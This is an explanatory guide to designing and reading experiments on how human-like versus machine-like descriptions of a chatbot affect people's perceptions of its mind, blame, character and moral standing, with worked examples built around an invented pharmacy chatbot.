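# Describing a chatbot as human-like: how to run and read experiments on moral and character judgments

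## What these experiments vary and what they measure

People often describe a chatbot as they would a person, saying that it "thinks", "wants to help" or "lied". Others describe it as a program that processes text. To test whether the wording affects people's judgments, researchers can have different groups read different descriptions of the same chatbot and then judge it.

In an invented example, an online pharmacy runs a chatbot for its customers. Half of the participants read that the chatbot "thinks about each question, remembers what customers tell it and wants them to get well". The other half read that it "processes each question, stores customers' input and generates output that fits their records". Everyone then reads the same vignette, a short written scenario in which a customer asks whether two medicines are safe together, the chatbot says yes, and the customer ends up in hospital.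 Both groups answer the same questions about how much the chatbot can think or feel, how much blame it deserves, whether it is honest, and whether it would be wrong to mistreat it.

Researchers assign the descriptions at random, so the two groups should be much alike in age, politics, experience with chatbots and everything else. If their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the description caused the difference. It is harder to tell which part of the description caused it. "Wants them to get well" suggests a mind, but it may also suggest a careful company and a well-tested product. The pharmacy example therefore probably violates information equivalence, the requirement that two descriptions differ only in what they lead readers to believe about the attribute under study.

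### Design, description and belief

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) includes imagined as well as real behavior in its definition, so a person can anthropomorphize a chatbot without having used it. This definition suits experiments on chatbots, whose participants often know the system only from a paragraph of text.

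"Human-like" can refer to a system's design, the language people use about it, or what readers come to believe about it, and an experiment has to keep these apart. The pharmacy could design its chatbot to have a name, a face and a habit of writing "I'm so sorry to hear that". A journalist could write that the chatbot "understands" its customers even if no one has changed the software. This is human-like framing, a description or presentation that invites people to see a system as human-like, whatever the system does. The term "anthropomorphism" applies only to the reader's belief. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction between how a system is designed or presented and how people interpret it, but they group design and presentation together.

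In the pharmacy experiment, the chatbot's design stays fixed, the wording of its description varies, and what participants believe about it is one of the results. The wording may not change that belief as intended. An engineer may read that the chatbot "wants" customers to get well and take it as a figure of speech. A lonely customer may read about processing and output and still feel that the chatbot cares. Experimenters therefore add a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the framing changed the perception it was meant to change.

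Even ordinary grammar can suggest that a chatbot is human-like. Freire and colleagues point out that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb casts ChatGPT as a speaker. They grant that this may not cause anthropomorphism by itself, only strengthen it.

### The two dimensions of mind perception

Mind perception is how much mental capacity people see in an entity, whether or not it has any. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used 2,399 completed online surveys to test whether people see mind as a single scale, with a rock at one end and an adult human at the other. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of 13 characters on one question, such as which of the two is more capable of feeling pain. The characters included a frog, a dog, a baby, an adult man, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Eighteen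 of the questions concerned mental capacities and six concerned personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance. They named the first Experience, the capacity to feel, which included items such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. They named the second Agency, the capacity to plan and act, which included items such as self-control, morality, memory and planning. God was rated high on Agency and low on Experience, a combination that a single scale of "more or less mind" could not represent.

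Some capacities load on both dimensions. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) lists the loadings, which show how strongly each capacity goes with each dimension. Hunger loads .97 on Experience and .15 on Agency, while self-control loads .18 and .97. But thought loads .68 on Experience and .73 on Agency, and joy loads .67 and .60. So an experimenter who writes that a chatbot "thinks" to raise only its perceived agency may well raise its perceived experience as well.

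The distinction became influential because of its link to moral judgment. One question asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Answers correlated strongly with Agency (0.82) and only weakly with Experience (0.22). Another question asked which character it would be more painful for the respondent to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with Experience (0.85) and weakly with Agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connect this to a distinction they trace to Aristotle. On their account, perceived agency goes with moral agency, which means being seen as able to do right or wrong and to deserve blame or praise. Perceived experience goes with moral patiency, which means being seen as something that can be wronged and whose welfare counts.

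Those correlations come from comparing 13 very different characters. A frog and an accountant, for example, differ in many ways besides perceived self-control, so the correlations cannot show that people would blame a given chatbot more if they came to see more agency in it, which is what a framing experiment tests. The link between Agency and punishment is also partly built into the measure, because one of the capacities that make up Agency is "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". The robot's description was also a framing. Every respondent read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that perceives social signals and delivers "his own signals" back. Because nobody read a more neutral description, the survey cannot show how much of Kismet's score was due to the robot and how much to the description.

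Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand every moral wrong as an agent causing a patient to suffer, and that they tend to typecast others as either agents or patients. If typecasting extends to chatbots, a description that makes one look like a capable agent could lower people's concern for it, an effect that a single scale of "humanness" would hide.

### Blame, character and moral standing

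Blame is a judgment about one act, such as the pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer about the medicines. Participants who say the chatbot deserves blame for that answer treat it as a moral agent, at least for the purposes of the questionnaire. They can think it caused the harm without treating it as a moral agent. A faulty thermometer can also cause a wrong dose, but few people blame the thermometer. Participants may also blame the pharmacy or the developer.

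A character judgment concerns lasting traits such as honesty, warmth or cruelty. Someone might blame the chatbot for the answer about the medicines but still call it honest, because it made a mistake and did not set out to deceive. Someone else might read a week of harmless conversations and decide that the chatbot is cold. Character traits don't clearly fit either of the two dimensions. Honesty seems closer to agency, since lying takes a plan, and warmth seems closer to experience, but in the 2007 survey, liking one of the survey's characters correlated with both dimensions.

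To measure moral patiency, the scenario has to make the chatbot the possible victim. Suppose that the customer recovers, comes back furious and spends an hour typing insults at the chatbot. Participants can be asked whether the customer wronged the chatbot, and whether it would matter, for the chatbot's own sake, if the pharmacy deleted it. A participant can answer no to both and still assign the chatbot plenty of blame. Freire and colleagues stress that crediting a system with competence or agency does not automatically mean crediting it with experience or welfare. An experiment that asks only about blame therefore does not show whether participants feel moral concern for the chatbot.

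### Two meanings of priming

In the broad sense, priming means exposing people to material before a judgment in order to influence it. Describing a chatbot to participants does this openly. In social psychology, the word usually has a narrower meaning, and priming of that kind has a bad reputation. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) describes the typical set-up as a cue that looks unrelated to the task and activates ideas without the person's awareness.

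In a famous 1979 experiment on character judgment, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences, many of which formed hostile phrases, and then rate a man whose behavior in a short text was ambiguous. The hostile phrases raised ratings of the man's hostility by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate this effect under the most favorable conditions they could arrange. Twenty-nine labs each ran the original materials and a version of their own, pretested to avoid a floor effect, in which ratings bunch at the bottom of the scale and differences become hard to detect or interpret. The study measured the effect as d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. It found d = 0.09 with the original materials (2,123 people) and d = 0.05 with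 the new ones (2,579 people), neither significantly different from zero.

Another well-known finding was that people who had worked with words about old age walked more slowly when they left the laboratory. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, timed the walkers automatically and found no such effect. In a second experiment, they also varied what the experimenters expected, and people walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to.

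Other social priming findings have also replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings, and 17% of the replications produced a significant effect in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications that included an original author succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was d = 0.002. Defenders of priming reply that the effects depend on details of context that are not yet fully understood, and a large meta-analysis from 2023 concluded that the effect is real. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that a meta-analysis of a biased literature inherits the bias, and that corrections for it are imperfect. Defenders would also have to explain why the right context so rarely occurs when the original authors are absent, which would be difficult.

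Doubts about hidden influence count for little against experiments that describe a chatbot openly. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) mentions studies in which researchers described a chatbot to users as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional and looked at how warm and competent it then seemed. Those users knew what they had read and that it was about the chatbot. A person who reads that a chatbot remembers what customers tell it, and then rates its memory as good, is using information in the ordinary way. A strong effect of an open description is therefore not evidence that hidden influence works.

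Open descriptions have their own weakness, because participants can see what the experimenter expects and may answer accordingly. Cues that reveal this expectation are called demand characteristics. A paragraph about a chatbot that "wants" things, followed immediately by a question about whether it has wants, is a fairly obvious example.

### Where the ideas come from

Framing already mattered with the first chatbot. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence using a template and rearranged the pieces into a reply. He compared this to a foreigner who understands only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. ELIZA worked best when users were told to type to it as they would talk to a psychiatrist. If a psychiatrist responds to a story about a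 boat ride with "Tell me about boats", people assume the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. In Weizenbaum's account, users themselves supplied the background knowledge and insight that ELIZA seemed to have.

Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum then asked what part the initial instruction played in this, and what people would come to believe about ELIZA if they knew from the start that it was a machine. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for users' tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanism justifies.

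In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues ran a series of experiments called "computers are social actors". In the best-known one, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. With ten students per group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as though students were sparing the computer's feelings. The program never used "I" or emotional language. Nass and Moon later argued that anthropomorphism could not explain such results, and that people apply social habits to computers automatically, without believing that computers are people.

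That politeness may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and got 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been polite to both. The replication did not involve chatbots, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still expects the older theory to hold for them because they are new and give stronger social cues. Framing experiments need to distinguish polite behavior from belief that the chatbot has a mind, and a rating scale about the chatbot's mind measures the belief.

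In their three-factor theory, Epley and colleagues propose that people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit the case, when they want to deal effectively with the thing in front of them, and when they lack connection with other people. Describing a chatbot as human-like most directly affects the first factor. The other two depend largely on the person and the situation, so the same description could have a larger effect on a lonely reader than on a sociable one.

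The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the terms for contrasting the descriptions. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. The physical stance involves tracing the machine's electrical states, which is hopeless in practice. The design stance involves knowing the program and assuming that it works as built. The intentional stance involves treating the machine as having information and goals, and working out the most rational move. The intentional stance works best for an opponent, while the physical stance works best for a repairman. The choice is practical and doesn't commit anyone to the view that the computer is conscious or belongs to the moral community.

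"Processes each question" invites the design stance, and "wants them to get well" invites the intentional stance. People take the intentional stance readily, however. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people will say a car has a mind of its own while knowing that it has no brain. They add that taking the stance means treating a thing as either having a mind or lacking one, whereas people's attributions seem to vary along two dimensions, agency and experience. Beliefs, goals and rational choice belong mostly to agency. A description could therefore lead people to treat the pharmacy's chatbot as a rational agent without making them feel sorry for it.

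## Writing the human-like and the machine-like description

Almost any wording that makes a system seem more human also gives readers other information about it. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) quotes an example from research by Kopp and colleagues on factory robots. Some people read that "Paul waits patiently during employees' lunch break", others that "UR-5 is switched to idle mode". The first description gives the robot a man's name instead of a model number, presents it as patient, and has it do the waiting itself, while the second implies that someone else switches it to idle.

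An experimenter has to choose one kind of framing to study and keep the others constant. The usual kinds are a name and biography, mental verbs, grammar that makes the system the actor, a message about what the system is, a stated motive, and cues in the system's own speech.

### Names, verbs and grammar

A name makes a system easier to picture as an individual, but it often also suggests a gender, and sometimes an age or a nationality. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites work on Siri and Alexa in which names and simulated personality traits shaped what users thought AI could do. A title can be more misleading. Petersen and Almor called their system "Dr. A.I.", and one participant later recalled that "An online Dr. passed out a medication", apparently without realizing that the story involved an AI. If the description includes a biography, readers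 may also take a job or ten years of experience as evidence of skill.

The simplest remedy is to use the same name in both versions. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) did this with a set of invented products in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. Their email app was called Cameron and their system for juries was called Judy in both versions. This kept gender constant, but it also gave the plain versions a human name.

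Mental verbs are easier to control. Inie and colleagues wrote each product description in fewer than 80 words and swapped four or five phrases. Their restaurant app either "remembers" a user's ratings or "stores" them, which changes little else about the app. Their investment app uses its data either "to predict promising investment opportunities" or "to classify" them, which also changes how useful the app sounds, because an investor would rather have a prediction than a label. Verbs of thinking tend to make a product seem more competent as well as more likely to have a mind.

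Substituting a technical term can also change what readers think the product is. In the plain version of Cameron, "automatic pattern matching" replaced "artificial intelligence", and one participant wrote of the app, "I'd trust it more than any AI". Another preferred a plain description of legal software because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) cites research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than terms such as "decision support systems". Unless the experiment is about the label, both descriptions should use the same one.

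A sentence can make a system the actor without using a mental verb. Petersen and Almor give a pair of sentences about a fictitious product: "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI to identify early-stage cancer", and "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors to identify early-stage cancer". The facts are the same, but the second sentence gives the credit to the software rather than the doctors. Their experiment used this kind of change to study responsibility for harm, and Petersen (2025) reports that it can also raise an AI's perceived responsibility for good outcomes.

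This method can also change whether readers think a person is operating the system. When Inie and colleagues changed a bus that "drives people" into one that "is used to transport people", one participant chose the plain version because "There is both a person driving it and an AI in it", although the description mentioned no driver. Their naval drone "autonomously patrols waterways" in one version and "is positioned over waterways" in the other, so readers of the second could easily imagine an operator. Autonomy itself affects judgments of harm, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) manipulates an AI's level of agency. An experiment on wording should therefore keep the AI's autonomy the same in both descriptions.

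### Messages and motives

An experimenter can also tell people directly what kind of thing the system is. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made short videos that presented large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. The videos had the same narrator, structure and explanation of how the models learn from data.

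The three videos still differed in more than their message. The machine video taught viewers how a model predicts the next word, the tool video gave tips on writing requests, and the companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The first two showed the model as a labeled box, and the third showed it as a robot. Videos like these can test how a familiar style of public talk affects people, but they can't show which difference between the videos caused the effect.

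Stating a chatbot's motive can also make it seem kind. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) cites a study by Swiderska and Küster in which robots with benevolent intentions seemed more capable of feeling than robots with malevolent or neutral ones. A chatbot that "wants customers to get well" may therefore seem more capable of feeling because it is kind, not because it wants something. If the experiment measures character, the description also comes close to giving participants the answer. One way to separate the effects of kindness and wanting is to add a version in which the chatbot wants to sell more medicine, so that both versions give it a want but only one want is kind.

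### Cues in the system's own speech

Participants may also read a conversation with the chatbot. The two groups then see the system behave differently, so its apparent design changes as well as its framing. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for writing or editing such conversations. The team collected 395 exchanges from 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts, in which someone had called a system human-like or its output harmful. At least two researchers annotated each output, and the team sorted the results into 19 types of expression.

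The table gives eight of them. DeVrio and colleagues did not measure effects on moral judgment, so the last column is an inference from their definitions.

| Type of expression | Example from a real system | Judgment it could affect directly |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "I find myself pondering questions" | Agency |
| Intention | "I try to be respectful and polite" | Agency and blame |
| Morality | "I have a duty to serve the users of Bing Chat" | Blame |
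| Emotions | "I can feel happy, sad, angry" | Experience |
| Vulnerability | "I felt hurt and angry by your actions and words" | Moral concern |
| Personality | "I'm being honest and gossipy" | Honesty |
| Relationships | "I'm here to be a supportive friend" | Warmth |
| Embodiment | "I sit quietly for a while every day" | Experience, if readers believe it |

The other eleven are self-assessment, identity, comparison with others, opinions, reciprocation, pretense or authenticity, following conventions, agreeableness or its opposite, a right to privacy, awareness of time, and deliberate choices of style. DeVrio and colleagues also propose five "lenses" for examining any output: whether it suggests internal states, a social position, a material existence, autonomy, or skill in communication. One sentence can suggest several of these at once.

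The taxonomy is most useful for finding human-like cues in lines that look mechanical. "I'm just a language model!" can suggest that the system is able to assess itself and compare itself with people, even though it seems a natural reply for the machine-like condition. "I'm sorry" may come across as regret, as accepting responsibility or as mere politeness, so if the chatbot apologizes in only one condition, the apology can change how much people blame it without changing how much of a mind they think it has. A plainer machine-like reply, such as "No interaction found", would drop "I".

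The annotators deliberately interpreted "human-like" broadly, because people differ in what they find human-like. The 19 types are therefore candidates for what makes a chatbot seem human-like. The taxonomy doesn't show whether a claim to have a body has more effect than a claim to have duties, or whether either affects a particular group of readers.

### Editing a text by rule

Experimenters who start from an existing text need rules for editing it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and produced two versions of each. To make a text less human-like, the editor first replaces verbs that imply human capacities with verbs that don't, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of "thinking about" it. The editor then rewrites sentences in which the system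 acts so that people use the system instead. To make a text more human-like, the editor reverses both rules.

The rules give four combinations. "AI is crafting content" has a human verb and makes AI the actor. "AI is producing content" changes only the verb, "AI is being used to craft content" changes only the grammar, so that AI is no longer the actor, and "AI is being used to produce content" changes both. Hou and colleagues treat only the last as free of human-like language. An experimenter could test all four to learn whether the verb or the grammar matters, which comparing only the first and last can't show.

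The editors also had to preserve the original's meaning and keep the text readable. These aims conflict with making the contrast as strong as possible, as some of their edits show. The table also includes a pair from Glessmer's *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, a blog post summarizing later work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender on rewriting human-like language.

| Human-like | Machine-like | What else changes | Source |
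|---|---|---|---|
| "the model answers" | "the model outputs an answer" | Very little | Hou and colleagues |
| "how they think and make the decisions they do" | "the mechanisms behind them" | The text no longer mentions decisions | Hou and colleagues |
| "smart engines which make predictions" | "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions" | Praise disappears and companies appear | Hou and colleagues |
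| "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" | The students may not have benefited | Glessmer |

The pair about companies causes the most trouble in an experiment on blame. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, but one version of the text had already put companies in charge of the system. Naming the company in both versions helps but can't remove the difference entirely, because the second rule is meant to change who acts.

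Applying the rules also takes judgment. "The model outputs an answer" counts as machine-like even though the model is the subject of the verb, but "AI is producing content" does not. The distinction seems to depend on how independent the action sounds, and two careful editors could disagree about it. Researchers could measure how often they disagree by having both edit the same passage separately.

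### What to compare it with

The human-like description needs a comparison group, and what that group reads determines what the experiment can show. If it reads no description, the experiment measures what the human-like text adds to the ideas people already have, which is useful for studying an advertisement, for example. But the groups then also differ in whether they read anything at all, and some effects come simply from receiving information. In a study by Chen and colleagues, people who watched any of three videos were more confident in their ratings of the models' mental capacities than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), although their ratings were no higher on average.

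A neutral description gives both groups the same facts, so the experiment can test what the human-like wording adds. Neutral words are hard to find because people ordinarily say that chatbots answer, help and make mistakes. Using such words as often as usual already makes a description somewhat human-like, but avoiding them entirely makes it read like a manual. The most defensible neutral version is probably the one an ordinary journalist would write, provided that the experimenter reports it in full.

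An actively mechanical description stresses that the system is a machine. It gives the largest contrast with the human-like description, so it suits an experimenter who wants to know whether wording can matter at all. However, a difference between the groups may come as much from the mechanical text lowering the ratings as from the human-like text raising them. In Chen and colleagues' study, viewers of the tool video trusted the models' outputs more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31), and the group without a video fell in between. Without that third group, a reader might conclude that the companion video reduced trust, when the tool video may have increased it.

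A mechanical description can affect people even when it doesn't change how much mind they perceive. Compared with no video, the machine and tool videos did not measurably change how much mind people saw in the models, but they did make people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 and 5.39, against 4.70 without a video). The machine video also made people feel more positive about the models. An experimenter who can run three groups should include the human-like, neutral and mechanical versions. With only two groups, the neutral version is the better comparison for most questions about everyday language, because few people outside a laboratory will ever read the mechanical one.

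Inie and colleagues instead showed each participant both styles at once, on two different products, and asked which product they would trust more. They randomly assigned which product got the human-like text, so differences between the products cancel out on average, but they still add a lot of noise. For example, one participant chose the restaurant app over the investment app because it "only deals with hobbies/past times as opposed to finances". Seeing the two styles together may also make it easier for participants to guess the purpose of the study.

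### Length, tone, strength and pretesting

Machine-like descriptions tend to be longer than human-like ones. In Inie and colleagues' study, the human-like description of the bus has 44 words and the machine-like one has 57. Every sentence is longer in the machine-like version. For instance, a bus that "avoids" obstacles became one that "has algorithms for avoiding" them. Readers may also like a chatbot more simply because its description is better written. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that packing so many human-like phrases into so little text made their language contrived, and one participant chose the machine-like version of the naval drone for its "more engaging and descriptive presentation".

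Length also affects how much participants absorb. Hou and colleagues gave each person seven to eight pages to read, followed by a reading test, and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right. Of the 200 people who read each version of the text on language models, 38 failed the test in the plain group and 25 in the human-like group. The difference could be chance. But if the plain text was harder, the people left in that group were better readers on average, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. A short description with one easy question about its content avoids most of this problem.

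A human-like description can be too subtle or too strong. If an experimenter changes only three verbs in a page of text, participants may not notice. If the text calls the system one of the "social and intelligent beings", a phrase from the companion video's conclusion, participants will notice, but they will also have been told much of what the questionnaire is about to ask. A reasonable middle course is to describe mental activity in an ordinary situation without claiming in general terms that the system has a mind.

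Pretesting can catch many of these problems before the main study. Inie and colleagues tried their descriptions on 37 people from their personal networks and made small edits to clear up misunderstandings. Some readers in the main study still decided that Cameron wasn't AI. It is better to recruit strangers from the same pool as the main sample, show each of them one version, and ask them to retell it in their own words. They should then rate how competent, kind and independent the system seems, whether they pictured a man or a woman, and how easy the text was to read. The versions should differ on the intended attribute and as little as possible on the others. A pretest with 20 people per version will reveal a large mismatch but not a small one, so a nonsignificant difference in competence is weak evidence that the versions match.

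### A worked pair

Suppose the online pharmacy from the earlier example is back, and the experimenter wants to know whether verbs of thinking change how much people blame its chatbot for a wrong answer. Both chatbots and both texts below are invented. This is a first draft of the kind that comes easily:

| Human-like draft | Machine-like draft | Unintended difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clara works for an online pharmacy and answers customers' questions. | MQ-4 is a program that an online pharmacy uses to answer customers' questions. | Gender and status. Clara could be a human employee. |
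| She understands questions even when customers phrase them badly. | It matches the words in each question to a database. | Capability. MQ-4 may fail on a badly phrased question. |
| She remembers what customers have told her. | It stores what customers have typed. | Small, though "remembers" suggests that Clara will use the information. |
| If two medicines look dangerous together, she decides whether to warn the customer. | If two medicines are on a list of dangerous pairs, it alerts a pharmacist. | Autonomy. A pharmacist could catch MQ-4's error. |
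| She cares about her customers and wants them to get well. | It produces an answer in under two seconds. | Warmth and salience. One text ends on kindness, the other on speed. |

If participants blame Clara more, they may think that she was skilled enough to know better, that she alone made the decision, or that she betrayed people she claimed to care about. The revision uses the same name, label and facts in both descriptions, and changes only the words that describe how the chatbot handles a question.

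> **Human-like (invented):** An online pharmacy runs an AI chatbot called Pellin. When a customer types a question about a medicine, Pellin reads the question, thinks about it and remembers what the customer has typed before. It then considers whether the medicine is safe to take with the customer's other medicines and tells the customer its conclusion. No employee sees the answer first.

> **Machine-like (invented):** An online pharmacy runs an AI chatbot called Pellin. When a customer types a question about a medicine, Pellin scans the question, processes it and retrieves what the customer has typed before. It then computes whether the medicine is safe to take with the customer's other medicines and displays its result to the customer. No employee sees the answer first.

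Each version has 57 words. Both open with the same sentence, which mentions the pharmacy, so neither group has more reason to think of the company. "Pellin" and "it" should suggest no particular gender, but the pretest has to confirm that, since readers may take "Pellin" for a surname or a girl's name.

The second sentence removes the difference in how well the chatbot handles questions. Both Pellins have access to the same history, but "thinks about it" may still suggest a chatbot that can cope with an unusual case, while "processes it" may suggest a fixed routine.

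The third sentence is the riskiest. "Computes" can suggest arithmetic, and so an answer that is hard to doubt, whereas "considers" suggests weighing things up and perhaps getting them wrong. That would make the machine-like chatbot seem more capable, the reverse of the problem in the first draft. "Considers" also suggests discretion, even though both chatbots do the same job. "Tells the customer" is slightly warmer than "displays its result to the customer", and "gives the customer an answer" could replace both with little loss.

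The last sentence keeps the chatbot's autonomy the same in both versions by ruling out a human check. It also draws attention to the missing check, so participants may blame the pharmacy heavily whichever version they read. That would leave less blame for the chatbot and less room for the verbs to affect it. Moving the sentence to the middle would make it less prominent. If pretest readers still rate Pellin as more accurate in one version, the experimenter can add the same test result to both, such as 96 of 100 answers correct, and run the pretest again.

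## Checking whether people see more mind in the system

The two descriptions of Pellin, the invented pharmacy chatbot, differ in a few verbs. The experimenter needs a manipulation check to test whether readers of the human-like version see more of a mind in Pellin, because blaming it more doesn't establish that they do. Researchers usually ask a few questions about agency and experience, have people rate a long list of mental capacities, or ask how human-like the system seems. These methods can give quite different results for the same chatbot.

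### Short scales

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured each dimension of mind with two questions adapted from the 2007 survey. For agency, they asked to what extent something can "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". For experience, they asked to what extent it can experience pain and pleasure, physical or emotional. Participants answered from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), and the researchers averaged the two answers for each dimension.

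The four questions are quick to answer but leave a lot out. The descriptions of Pellin vary its thinking and remembering, but neither agency question mentions those. A reader could believe that Pellin thinks and still think it makes no sense to ask about its self-control. The pain and pleasure questions, by contrast, overlap too much. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to different questions move together, was .97 out of a possible 1, so the second question added almost nothing to the first.

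Some short scales combine agency and experience into one score. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants rate whether an agent has a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and the ability to experience emotions. The average of these seven ratings can rise because people see more intention or because they see more feeling. Since agency and experience may affect moral judgment differently, an experimenter who uses such a scale should also report the ratings for each item.

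A manipulation check has to ask about the system being described, not about people's general tendency to anthropomorphize. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) measures the general tendency with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which asks about the minds of various non-human things. It then uses part of the Godspeed questionnaire to ask whether one particular system seems natural, conscious or lifelike. A description of Pellin should change only the Godspeed ratings. The general questionnaire can show whether the description has more effect on people who anthropomorphize readily, if they fill it in before reading about Pellin.

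### Long lists and factor analysis

A long list lets researchers find out which capacities people group together instead of deciding beforehand. Chen and colleagues began with 40 capacities from earlier research and replaced six after eight people thought aloud while rating a draft list. They removed items such as "detecting odors" and "feeling nauseated" and added items such as "knowing things" and "paying attention". Choices like these affect the results because a factor analysis can only find dimensions among the capacities on the list.

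Chen and colleagues assigned each capacity to the factor on which it loaded most strongly and got three groups, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological. They had planned to use categories from earlier work, but switched because their method of collecting data was so different.

The 2007 survey found two dimensions rather than three, but it analyzed a different kind of variation, so there is no particular reason for the results to match. Gray and colleagues correlated average ratings across 13 characters, including a frog and God, so their dimensions describe differences between characters. Chen and colleagues asked all their participants about language models, and the resulting factors describe how people differ in their opinions of that one technology.

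The number of factors also depends on the researchers' choices. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* used the 2007 capacities to measure a robot's perceived mind and at first found three factors, including one for morality and understanding emotions. The researchers then set the analysis to extract two. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found two components in ratings of ChatGPT, "experience" and "intelligence", but they had chosen their 20 mental states to represent those two. Two dimensions are a convenient summary for a framing experiment, and it is safest to decide which items belong to each dimension before collecting the data.

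The names of the factors can mislead too. Chen and colleagues' "emotional" group includes having thoughts, intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness. Most people would not call any of these an emotion, so a higher "emotional" score may not mean that people attribute more feeling to a chatbot.

### Direct ratings of human-likeness

The quickest check is a single question. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), users of companion chatbots rate them on a seven-point scale from "Completely machine-like" to "Completely human-like". This wording treats the two as opposites. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which similarly contrasts mechanistic and mentalistic descriptions of robots, acknowledges that this opposition is an assumption. Someone who thinks a chatbot is entirely a machine but also talks just like a person has no suitable answer on such a scale, because choosing the midpoint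 would make them look undecided when their opinion is firm.

The meaning of "human-like" is also unclear. In *The right kind of human-like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) studied how 373 participants perceived text-based conversational agents. The paper distinguishes human-likeness of appearance, capacity and personality. In the factor analysis, capacity had four parts: the capacity to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose and to think. Personality had three (competence, warmth and morality). The paper recommends combining direct questions about human-likeness with indirect questions about particular features.

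Their typology matters for experiments on character because warmth and morality are character judgments, which the description of Pellin might affect. If people call Pellin human-like because it seems kind, the direct rating partly measures the outcome, so a correlation between "human-likeness" and kindness would not be a discovery. A check on perceived mind should therefore use questions about capacities.

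In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of the same language model. The most human-like version had a name, used slang and emojis, varied its response speed and asked friendly follow-up questions. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the least human-like version, but the researchers found no significant difference in how conscious, intelligent or competent it seemed. The experiment varied the chatbot's design rather than its description, but an experimenter who had asked only how human-like it seemed could easily have reported that people saw more of a mind in it.

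Asking people whether a chatbot has a capacity may also make them more likely to say it does. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of 1,100 people rated a chatbot as conscious after talking to it for about four minutes. But when the researchers asked what had made the chatbot feel human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The researchers suggest that rating scales may prompt people to endorse traits they would not otherwise bring up. However, the open question was about reasons, so someone who thought the chatbot was conscious might still have cited its quick replies. The 75% may be too high, but the open answers don't show that the true figure is close to zero.

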